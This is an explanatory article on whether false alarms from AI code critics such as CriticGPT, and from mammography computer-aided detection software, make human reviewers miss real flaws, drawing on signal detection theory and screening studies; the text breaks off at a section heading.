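# How False Alarms from AI Critics Affect Human Reviewers' Ability to Catch Real Flaws

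## What AI critics and computer-aided detection do, and how reviewers are scored

An AI critic is a model that checks a piece of work, such as a computer program or a written answer, and flags possible flaws for a human reviewer, who then decides whether the work is sound. Critics miss some flaws and report others that do not exist. These false alarms take up the reviewer's time. The question is whether they also make the reviewer more likely to miss real flaws.

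Radiologists have used a similar tool, computer-aided detection (CAD), since the late 1990s. CAD software marks suspicious places on a medical image, most often a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and most of its marks fall on healthy tissue. Researchers have studied CAD for much longer than they have studied AI critics, so a good deal of the evidence comes from breast screening.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes several short programs with comments from CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4. These examples give an idea of what a reviewer faces. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder named /safedir, and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged this check as insecure, since a folder named /safedir2 would also pass. It also flagged two other points, about read-only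 access and printed error messages, whose severity it overstated. Another program had a pair of functions for encrypting and decrypting text. CriticGPT objected to the name under which the program imported its encryption library, and to the program discarding an authentication tag, which lets a recipient detect tampering. McAleese and colleagues reported that at least one of the comments on this program was a hallucinated bug, but did not say which. The objection about the tag is correct, so the one about the library is more likely to be hallucinated, but a reviewer needs some knowledge of cryptography to work that out.

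Reviewers will mark down sound code if they believe an invented bug, and may never get to a real bug further down if they spend ten minutes disproving it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that the people who rate its models' answers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. OpenAI did not break those mistakes down by type, so it is unclear how many were missed flaws.

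### Why developers use critics

Developers depend on human ratings to train and check language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that scored well. If the raters overlook some type of error, training rewards it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) proposed AI critics as a remedy, on the key assumption that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. With a critic's help, raters in the study found about 50% more flaws in summaries.

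There is little doubt that unaided raters miss errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among them 80.6%, and an AI rater with a search engine 87.7%. The workers were not trained fact-checkers, which may explain part of the gap. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, which is a reason to keep a person in the process even when the AI is more accurate overall.

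Professional contractors who rate answers miss errors too. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, contractors checked the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the figure was 6%. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. In the other 76%, the reported problem was minor or imaginary, or the contractor failed to recognise it.

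Volume is a further reason, at least for code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* tracked open-source AI projects from early 2024 to mid-2026. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines. Inside OpenAI an automated reviewer now reads every proposed code change, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported. They wanted the reviewer to show findings that maximise this quantity:

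P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a finding takes 5, and a false alarm does a further 5 minutes' worth of damage. A finding then breaks even if it has a 15% chance of being right. If the damage from a false alarm is 30 minutes, the break-even point rises to 39%. How noisy a critic should be therefore depends heavily on this damage, which would include real bugs missed because of false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues did not measure it and described their own balance as "an opinionated guess".

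### How computer-aided detection works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD system for screening mammograms, the ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998. Mammograms were then on film, so a laser scanner first turned each film into a digital image. *Expanding Horizons* (Retson and Eghtedari, 2023) describes two algorithms that then searched the image in parallel. One searched for calcifications, small calcium deposits that can accompany cancer, and required at least three bright spots above a set level. The other searched for masses, using radiating lines and changes of brightness at the border. The four images of a standard examination took about six minutes. The system then displayed markers over the suspicious areas on a screen.

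A cut-off determines which regions the software marks. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* (Mayo, Kent and colleagues, 2019) tested a newer AI-based system that scores each region from 0 (least suspicious) to 100 and marks only those that score above the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the software catches more cancers but also puts more marks on healthy tissue.

Under the original instructions, radiologists see the marks only after completing their initial reading. The marks are meant to reduce "observational oversights", according to the approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* explains that the radiologist looks at the highlighted areas and then checks the same places on the original film for anything missed. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009), in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*,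 add that radiologists must not dismiss their own suspicious findings because CAD did not mark them.

If radiologists followed these rules exactly, marks could only add findings. A false alarm might send a healthy woman for more tests, but it could hardly cause a miss, because the radiologist would have finished searching before seeing the mark. But a radiologist who expects marks might search less carefully the first time. Some software also shows its marks during the radiologist's standard reading, such as a program that a commenter described when the FDA (2020) reclassified these devices.

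*Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) reports that computer-aided detection placed a mean of 2.8 marks and a median of 2 on each of 1,832 examinations from ordinary practice. About 22% of the examinations had no marks, and one had 17. These counts include correct marks, but cancer is so rare in screening that nearly all of them must have been false. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* also found an average of 2.8 marks per case in a set of 120 cases, and 82% of the cases without cancer had at least one mark.

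Mayo and colleagues counted false marks separately. Conventional CAD produced 0.92 false marks per image, or between three and four per four-image examination, and put at least one on 83% of the 242 cases without cancer. The AI-based system produced 0.29 per image, or a little over one per examination, and put at least one on 52% of those cases. Both systems marked all the cancers, but there were only three, so the study provides little evidence about what the AI-based system might miss.

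Radiologists do not seem to ignore the marks, even when there are many. Schwartz and colleagues had suspected otherwise, but found that each additional mark was associated with about 4% more reading time. They could not confirm that radiologists spent the extra time studying the marks.

### How reviewers are scored

A mark is one place or problem that the software flags, for example with a triangle on a mammogram or a comment on a line of code. In the table's numerical examples, a critic reads 100 programs, 10 of which contain a bug. It flags 12 programs, and 8 of those contain a bug.

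| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all cases that contain a real flaw or cancer | 10 of the 100 programs have a bug: 10% |
| Sensitivity | The share of real flaws or cancers that the critic or reviewer catches | 8 of the 10 buggy programs: 80% |
| Specificity | The share of sound or healthy cases that the critic or reviewer correctly passes | 86 of the 90 sound programs: 96% |
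| Precision | The share of marks that point to something real | 8 of the 12 flags: 67% |
| Recall | Calling a screened woman back for more tests | A radiologist sees an unclear spot and asks for further images |
| Threshold | How much evidence a reviewer needs before calling something a flaw | A reviewer who reports only bugs they can reproduce has a high threshold |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking | A team treats a clean automated review as a guarantee, a risk that Trębacz and colleagues raise |

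Machine-learning researchers often use "recall" to mean sensitivity, which can cause confusion because the word has a different meaning in screening. In the sample Mayo and colleagues studied, radiologists recalled 21 of 245 women, a recall rate of 8.6%, and 18 of the 21 did not have cancer.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate as well as on the critic's quality. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short programs and return a verdict, an explanation and a fix. After checking the benchmark's labels, Farrag reported that the models accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. If 10 programs in every 100 are buggy, those rates yield about ten justified rejections and five unjustified ones, so roughly a third of rejections hit correct code. With the same error rates, that share falls to about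 12% if 30 programs in 100 are buggy and rises to about 85% if only one is. Screening also has a low base rate. In Mayo and colleagues' sample, conventional CAD marked all 3 cancer cases and put false marks on 200 others, so fewer than 2% of the marked cases were cancers.

To find out whether false alarms do harm, researchers have to score the human reviewer with and without the critic's marks, because the critic's own sensitivity doesn't show how the marks affect the reviewer. Even then, the cause of a drop in the reviewer's sensitivity is ambiguous. Suppose the critic raises a false alarm about line 10 of a program and misses a real bug on line 40. If the reviewer also misses the bug, the false alarm may have used up their attention, or the lack of a mark on line 40 may have reassured them. Researchers use "compliance" for acting on a mark and "reliance" for relaxing when there is no mark.

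Separating these effects requires three versions of the same task: one without a critic, one in which the critic runs but reports nothing, and one in which it reports only a false alarm. The difference between the first two versions shows the effect of the critic's silence, and the difference between the last two shows what the false alarm adds. A study that compares only the version without a critic and the version with a false alarm measures both effects combined.

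### How the two settings compare

A radiologist with CAD and a code reviewer with a critic have much the same job. Each looks for something that most cases do not contain, receives a list of suggestions, many of them wrong, and makes the final decision. Both tools also involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that models which hallucinated bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones, and lowering the cut-off in CAD has a similar effect. The likeness is weaker in some experiments than in daily work. McAleese and colleagues reported their main results on programs with known bugs, so real flaws were common.

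An AI critic gives reasons for its objections, while traditional CAD systems often gave neither an explanation nor a measure of how suspicious a region was, as Retson and Eghtedari point out. A written reason could help a reviewer dismiss a false alarm quickly if it is visibly bad, but it could also make the false alarm more persuasive and take longer to read.

A reviewer can sometimes test a critic's claim immediately. Farrag describes a model that rejected a function for computing greatest common divisors. The model traced the inputs 35 and 21 through the code to a step that repeated forever, and the program passed its tests once Farrag applied the proposed fix. Other claims take more work to test. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist reported that checking the code fully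 confirmed a claim about data leakage, while another thought a critic was right but could not be certain because they had not read all the code. Radiologists cannot immediately test the marks that computer-aided detection makes. Mayo and colleagues needed biopsies or at least two years of follow-up to establish which marks were false.

Follow-up eventually gives an answer for CAD, whereas flaws in text and code have no agreed boundary. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objected that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. Some readers would call that a serious omission and others a quibble. Contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed more when they had a description of a known bug. Supposedly objective labels can also be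 wrong. Farrag found defects in 79 programs whose "correct" labels had passed an audit, so some of the "false alarms" about those programs were true. For these reasons, published false-alarm rates for critics deserve more caution than those for CAD.

The order of work also differs. CAD's original instructions required a complete unaided reading first. When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a critic's help, they placed its comments in the contractors' answers before the contractors began, so contractors did no unaided reading first. Evidence from CAD used in its intended order may therefore understate how false alarms affect someone reviewing with a critic.

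## Theory: how false alarms can change a reviewer's threshold, attention and trust

Signal detection theory gives a way to work out how much a mark, or its absence, should change a reviewer's mind. It distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell flawed work from sound work and how much evidence the reviewer wants before reporting a flaw. False alarms could affect either.

### The basic model

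A reviewer who reads a code change forms an impression of how suspicious it looks, which the theory represents as a number x. Flawed changes look more suspicious on average, but some sound code looks odd and some bugs look harmless. In the simplest version of the theory, the values of x for sound changes form a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the values for flawed changes form a bell curve of the same width with a mean of d' (pronounced "d-prime"). A reviewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell sound changes from flawed ones, while one with a d' of 2 does fairly well, though the curves still overlap.

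The reviewer reports a flaw whenever x exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more flaws and also rejects more sound code, while d' stays the same. So a reviewer who starts missing flaws may have become worse at spotting them, or may simply be demanding more evidence. Researchers can distinguish these if they know H, the share of flaws that the reviewer reports, and F, the share of sound cases that the reviewer wrongly rejects:

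d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how much each type of error costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, combine these in a quantity called β. If correct decisions cost nothing, it comes to:

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrongful rejection)/(cost of a miss)

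where p is the base rate. The reviewer should report a flaw if the impression x is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed change as from a sound one. For the two bell curves, that likelihood ratio is exp(d'x − d'²/2). Setting it equal to β and solving for x gives the best threshold:

x* = d'/2 + ln(β)/d'

When β is 1, the threshold lies halfway between the two means. A reviewer should set it higher when flaws are rare and lower when misses are especially harmful. The base rate alone can have a large effect. If 1% of changes are flawed and both errors are equally harmful, a reviewer with a d' of 2 should set the threshold at about 3.3, and would then catch fewer than 10% of the flaws.

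### A worked example

Suppose 10 of 1,000 code changes are flawed. The reviewer has a d' of 2, and missing a flaw is 99 times as bad as rejecting a sound change. The rarity of flaws and the greater harm of missing them cancel out, so β is 1 and the best threshold is 1. Without a critic, the reviewer catches 84.1% of the flaws and rejects 15.9% of the sound changes.

Suppose the reviewer now also has a critic that flags 80% of the flawed changes and 20% of the sound ones. It raises 8 true flags and 198 false ones, a precision of 3.9%, which makes it much noisier than the models that Farrag tested. A flag is four times as likely on a flawed change as on a sound one, so after a flag β falls to 1/4 and the best threshold falls to 0.31. The absence of a flag is four times as likely on a sound change, so without a flag β rises to 4 and the best threshold rises to 1.69. Although 96% of the flags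 are false, a reviewer who uses these thresholds catches 88.8% of the flaws and rejects 11.2% of the sound changes, and both figures are better than they were without the critic.

If the critic flags 60% of the sound changes instead, there are 594 false flags and precision drops to 1.3%. A flag is then only 1.33 times as likely on a flawed change as on a sound one, so it should hardly move the threshold. The table shows the reviewer's results for different ways of responding to this critic. Total cost counts each wrongful rejection as 1 and each miss as 99.

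| Reviewer | Threshold after a flag | Threshold after silence | Flaws caught | Sound changes rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 1.00 (no flags) | 1.00 (no flags) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 314 |
| Critic flags 20% of sound changes, best thresholds | 0.31 | 1.69 | 88.8% | 11.2% | 222 |
| Critic flags 60%, reviewer adapts | 0.86 | 1.35 | 84.8% | 15.3% | 303 |
| Critic flags 60%, reviewer keeps the old thresholds | 0.31 | 1.69 | 88.8% | 24.6% | 354 |
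| Critic flags 60%, reviewer ignores flags but still trusts silence | 1.00 | 1.69 | 79.7% | 11.3% | 313 |

A reviewer who adapts still does slightly better than one without a critic. In general, an ideal reviewer can't do worse on average by having a critic, because they could always ignore a useless one.

The reviewer who keeps the old thresholds does worse than with no critic because they reject about 243 sound changes instead of 111, while catching as many flaws as before. A reviewer who ignores the flags but trusts the absence of flags misses more flaws than with no critic. They also wrongly reject fewer sound changes, so the total cost barely changes. A study that measured only overall accuracy or cost could easily overlook the extra missed flaws.

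False alarms therefore do harm only if the reviewer gives flags or their absence the wrong weight, or if dealing with the flags uses up attention. The table leaves out the effect on attention because its figures are for a reviewer who reads every change equally well, however many flags there are. Suppose checking 602 flags makes the reviewer hurry, and d' falls modestly, from 2 to 1.5. Even with the best thresholds for that d', the reviewer would catch only 78.4% of the flaws and reject 21.8% of the sound changes, which is worse than reviewing without the critic.

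The example also assumes that critic and reviewer make their errors independently, which is unlikely. *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers judged 60 cancers. Readers without CAD missed a cancer 741 times, and the software correctly marked the cancer in only 314 of those cases. Cancers that were hard for people to detect tended to be hard for the software too.

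This makes trusting the critic's silence more dangerous than the table suggests. Suppose the flaws the critic misses are also subtler to the reviewer, with a mean x of 1 instead of 2. The reviewer would catch 50% of them with the unaided threshold, but only 24% with the example's recommended threshold after silence, 1.69. Running the same critic twice doesn't provide an independent opinion either. Farrag had the models repeat 167 reviews in which they had rejected correct programs, and only 28 of the verdicts changed to acceptance.

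### Routes from a false alarm to a missed flaw

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) diagrammed the ways a computer aid can lead its user to overlook a problem, based on their research on CAD and earlier work in fields such as aviation. They thought complacency, which people often blame for these omissions, was too simple an explanation. Several of the routes in the diagram do not require the user to trust the software.

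Reviewers may take false alarms at face value. This leads directly to wrongful rejections, but it can also lead indirectly to misses. A screening programme can recall only so many women, and a software team can rework only so many changes. Reviewers who accept many false alarms may therefore have to demand stronger evidence before flagging anything else, to keep the total down. Alberdi and colleagues point out that raising one's threshold is a reasonable reaction to this pressure but can go too far. Even when the higher threshold is right on balance, the reviewer may miss some problems that they would have caught without the aid.

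Reviewers may instead learn to dismiss the flags, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Reviewers who ignored flags would return to their unaided performance if they also ignored the absence of flags. They would do worse than that if they started to treat a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on the software's risks, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe how this could happen. If a correct mark sits among several obviously false ones, the radiologist may decide that all the marks on that image are meaningless and dismiss a cancer that would have worried them had there been no marks. There is some evidence that radiologists do dismiss correct marks. In the worked example, a reviewer who raised their threshold for flagged items from 1 to 1.69 would catch 62% of the flagged flaws instead of 84%.

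False marks can also draw attention away from unmarked areas. Radiologists often described CAD's marks as distracting and confusing, according to the same chapter. If they spend longer on healthy tissue that CAD has marked, they have less time to find an unmarked cancer. Researchers can test this more directly with gaze data than with radiologists' decisions.

A false alarm may also end the search early. A code reviewer who has already decided to reject a change because of an invented bug has little reason to keep reading. If the author then revises the code to fix only the invented bug, a real one may survive into the next version. Some reviewers may also check only the places the critic lists. False alarms can encourage this, even though it depends on trusting that the unflagged parts are sound. Alberdi and colleagues argue that when examining every mark is already too much work, users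 are especially likely to cut short their search of unmarked areas.

Checking flags also takes time. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the 206 flags in the worked example take about 17 hours, and the noisier critic's 602 flags take about 50. Reviewers may not be able to save time by judging flags at a glance. Alberdi and colleagues found that radiologists using CAD cared about working out what a mark "meant" and why the software had placed it there. Some looked for an explanation even when they could tell that the tissue was benign. Pilots can't choose to skip collision-avoidance warnings, because their instructions require them to treat every one as genuine.

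All of these routes start with a mark, but the absence of a mark can cause misses too. A radiologist who is unsure about a spot may be reassured when CAD does not mark it. The software can also raise a radiologist's threshold for recall even if the radiologist follows the rules and never reverses a recall because a mark is absent. Knowing that marks are coming, the radiologist may put off recalling a woman with a borderline spot until the software has been checked. If no mark appears, she is not recalled.

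False alarms may affect how much weight reviewers give a critic's silence. In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that when most marks are false, the absence of a mark becomes more informative than its presence. The worked example partly supports this. When the critic flags 60% of sound changes, silence should raise the reviewer's threshold by 0.35, while a flag should lower it by only 0.14. But silence from the quieter critic should raise the threshold by 0.69, so the extra false alarms make silence weaker evidence that a change is sound. The result would be different if the developers had lowered the critic's cut-off, because the critic would then catch more flaws as well, and silence from a critic that flags nearly everything can be very strong evidence that a change is sound.

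Because the harm can arise in several ways, a remedy for one cause may worsen another. Alberdi and colleagues give the example of requiring people to record a provisional decision before they see any marks. This might stop them from taking an absence of marks to mean that nothing is wrong, but it takes time, and could make matters worse if the problem is that they are rushed.

### Compliance and reliance

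Researchers can study misweighting by measuring responses to marks separately from responses to silence, a distinction that comes from Meyer (2001), *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*. Students did a visual detection task in a simulated factory, with a warning light whose validity varied between groups. They partly adjusted to the light's validity but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment. Meyer suggested that compliance (the response to warnings) and reliance (the response to silence) are two dimensions of trust in a warning system.

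In the model, compliance is how far a mark lowers the reviewer's threshold, and reliance is how far silence raises it. An ideal reviewer's compliance would depend only on how often marks are right, and their reliance only on how often silence is right. False alarms that didn't change how often silence is right would therefore reduce compliance but not reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range (a failure), which happened on half of the trials. One group had no aid, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth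 group's alert never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The students' d' was 3.03 without an aid and 2.04 with the alert that gave false alarms, so they would have been better off without that alert. Their d' was 2.61 with the alert that missed failures, not significantly different from having no aid. False alarms also slowed the students' responses to real failures after a true alert. These took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds in the group whose alert was always right.

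The lower d' mainly reflected wrong reports of failure rather than missed failures. Students whose alert gave false alarms went along with 35% of the false alerts and made a few mistakes on silent trials, so they wrongly reported a failure on about 30% of the trials without one, compared with 7% in the group with the perfect alert. They still responded to 93% of the true alerts, compared with 96% in the other group. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false alarms cause delay and wrong reports, but only weak evidence that they cause misses.

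The false alarms damaged reliance as well. Silence from this alert was always correct, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the voice sounded. But during silent periods they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect alert did, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. Misses by the alert, however, did not affect compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms may be so noticeable that people stop trusting the system in general, without distinguishing between its two kinds of error. They also thought the greater number of interruptions might be to blame.

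One weakness of this design is that each faulty alert made only one type of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used cues that made both. Sixty students had two seconds to decide whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3, which half of the grids did. A red or green light beforehand indicated whether the system had detected one. For some students a red light was right 95% of the time and for others 75%, while a green light was right 90% of the time for both groups. In the noisier condition, the red light came on for about 31% of the grids without a 3, compared with about 5% in the other. The researchers calculated compliance and reliance from the students' thresholds, using blocks of trials without cues as a baseline:

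compliance = threshold without cues − threshold after a red light

reliance = threshold after a green light − threshold without cues

Students relied on green lights when red lights were right 95% of the time, but not when red lights were right only 75% of the time, even though the green lights were equally accurate in both cases. Changing the accuracy of green lights had no significant effect on compliance with red ones. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, reported the same asymmetry in thresholds and response times, but not in people's subjective estimates.

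These students received feedback after every trial and saw a light whether or not the system had detected a target, so it is harder to argue that they simply noticed false alarms more than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues thought that people might still pay more attention to alerts, or be more afraid of missing something and so stop relying on any system that makes mistakes.

Douer and Meyer found a similar pattern with a much noisier aid. Thirty students inspected simulated factory items, 40% of which were defective. The aid warned about 99.6% of the defective items but also about 65% of the good ones. When it gave a warning, the students' threshold was almost correct, at −0.1 against an ideal of −0.4, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. When it gave no warning, their threshold should have been 4.6, which means accepting nearly every item, but it was only 0.6. Their combined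 d' with the aid was 1.0, about the same as the task allowed them on their own. With ideal use of the aid, it could have been 1.4.

Losing trust in a critic's silence can help a reviewer find flaws, because someone who keeps checking unmarked code is more likely to find the bugs the critic missed. These experiments suggest that false alarms can reduce automation bias towards silence, but with more work for the reviewer. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that a large number of false marks makes radiologists rely more on silence. However, the laboratory tasks had far more targets than screening does, and participants got immediate feedback. A radiologist sees many unmarked images that turn out to be healthy, and may not learn for years that one of them contained a cancer. Reliance on silence could persist much more easily under those conditions.

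### Whether the cry-wolf effect occurs outside the laboratory

Experienced people doing their normal work may respond differently from students. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data surrounding 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. The alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may come too close to each other, and 47% of them were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more slow or missing responses to true ones, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts teach people to ignore true ones, "appeared to be absent."

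The controllers were already watching the aircraft and often responded before the alert sounded, so they did not depend on it to notice a problem. This may explain the result. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect, and they may have differed in other ways. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume a high false-alarm rate makes professionals stop listening. It is less informative about a reviewer who reads the critic's comments first and has no independent view of the code.

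Not all laboratory results show that false alarms are worse than misses, either. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, whereas compliance fell only after a larger drop in precision. The size of the cry-wolf effect probably depends on how easily people can check an alert and what they could lose by ignoring one.

### Signal detection and the oversight of AI

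*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and distinguishes whether signs of a problem are available to the overseer from whether the overseer notices them. This distinction is useful because the basic model assumes that the reviewer always looks at the evidence and only has to judge it. A reviewer who never reads the line containing a flaw will miss it, whatever their threshold.

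*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to the advice itself. A person has to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and may also have a general tendency to accept or reject it. Having no such tendency is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, but leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate. A reviewer's general trust or distrust of a critic therefore matters less if they can tell good critiques from bad ones.

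*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured how AI advice changes people's thresholds. In the study, 290 people in the UK judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A final group got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

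The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in d'. But people who saw recommendations required less evidence before accepting that a theme was present. Their thresholds were lower than in the group without AI by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with an added explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools. Without a recommendation, the exploration tools made no significant difference. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

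Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, which goes rather far for an experiment with lay participants and 20 trials each. In a search for flaws, the lower threshold would lead to fewer missed flaws and more wrongful rejections. The AI's recommendations could be wrong in either direction, and the researchers did not report thresholds separately for its false positives and false negatives. The study does show that the kinds of errors people make can change even when accuracy is equal, so tests of an AI critic should count missed flaws and wrongful rejections separately.

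## Screening records: what happened when detection software entered clinics

The first large report from a working clinic was favourable to CAD. At a breast centre in Plano, Texas, one of two radiologists read each of 12,860 screening mammograms without CAD, then immediately rechecked the places the software had marked. Freer and Ulissey (2001) found that the second look raised the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7% and increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%.

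These percentages come from small counts. *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*, in Oncology NEWS International, reports that the radiologists found 41 cancers in their first readings, 32 of which CAD had also marked. After checking CAD's marks, they found eight more, all at an early stage. The rise in recalls comes to about 154 women, or about 19 for each extra cancer.

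*Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography*, an AuntMinnie article, reports Freer telling a conference that CAD placed an average of 2.8 marks on each patient's films. The radiologists must therefore have looked at about 36,000 marks in the year. They dismissed 97.4% of them, a figure that Nover and colleagues cite. The eight extra cancers amount to one for roughly every 4,500 marks.

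The study is weak evidence that radiologists can cope with false alarms, because it could hardly have shown the opposite. The second look covered only the marked places, so the number of cancers found could go up but not down. The first reading was also a questionable baseline, because the radiologists knew that marks were coming. At the conference, Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago suggested that they might have overlooked calcifications because CAD was so good at finding them. In that case, they would have found some of the eight cancers themselves if they had never had CAD.

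A later study with the same reading order, *Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006), found a smaller benefit. CAD raised the number of cancers found in 21,349 mammograms from 105 to 113. The software marked 86 of the 113, so radiologists found the other 27 without a mark. Nine of the 49 cancers in Plano were also unmarked. A radiologist who came to rely on the absence of a mark would risk missing cancers like these.

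### Clinics before and after adopting CAD

To find out whether CAD changes the whole reading, including the first look, researchers have to compare readings made with CAD to readings by people who weren't expecting any marks. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues did this in a *New England Journal of Medicine* study, using records of more than 222,000 women screened between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three US states. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reports the study's results and the responses of several radiologists.

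After the seven facilities began using CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could easily have been chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

The d' calculated from these figures is 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after, which fits a change of threshold. The radiologists distinguished cancer from healthy tissue about as well as before but required less evidence to recall someone, as one would expect if they were acting on some of the false marks. Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, also blamed the many false marks for the fall in accuracy the study reported.

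The study does not show that false marks made radiologists miss cancers, but it cannot rule this out, because only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with CAD. The plausible range for sensitivity with CAD was about 77% to 89%, which is consistent with either a loss of a few percentage points or a substantial gain.

Fenton's group later repeated the study with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which used CAD. NEJM Clinician reports that the damage was much smaller. At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change. The larger study is the better guide to the typical effect and suggests that the earlier three-point drop in specificity was unusually large. The half-point drop still means five more healthy women recalled for every 1,000 screened.

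### How CAD's defenders replied

Several radiologists told Ridley that the 2007 study was unfair to CAD. Stamatia Destounis, of a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, pointed out that the radiologists using CAD had less experience with mammography, saw lower-risk patients, and were still learning how to respond to the marks. Andy Smith of Hologic, which owned the maker of the software, also objected that the women in the two groups differed.

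These differences matter most for one of the study's main results. Fenton's group estimated that radiologists had an 87.1% chance of rating a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without when they used CAD, and a 91.9% chance when they didn't. That comparison drew on all 43 facilities, so it depended on statistical adjustment for differences among them. The fall in specificity is harder to attribute to such differences, because it appeared within the same seven facilities, whose patients and radiologists had changed little.

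Fenton's answer to the objection about learning was also fairly convincing. The facilities had used CAD for an average of 18 months, and leaving out the first three months made little difference to the results. He found no sign that the effects faded with time, and added that an 18-month learning period would itself be important.

After the facilities adopted CAD, they found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The rate rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, although this too could have been chance. Researchers disagreed about whether finding more DCIS was a benefit. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, thought it was, because he expected most such cases to become invasive. Fenton replied that many might grow too slowly ever to cause trouble, or might be found in time at a later screening.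 Tommy Cupples, a radiologist who had also studied CAD, thought a study that ignored tumour size could not measure the benefit.

If Feig is right, CAD may have been worth its extra recalls. But radiologists using CAD could also find more DCIS while overlooking more invasive tumours, because CAD is particularly good at marking calcifications, which often accompany DCIS. At the seven facilities, the rate of invasive cancers found fell from 2.98 to 2.63 per 1,000. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they are a reason not to treat an unchanged total of cancers found as proof that radiologists missed nothing.

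### The same radiologists with and without CAD

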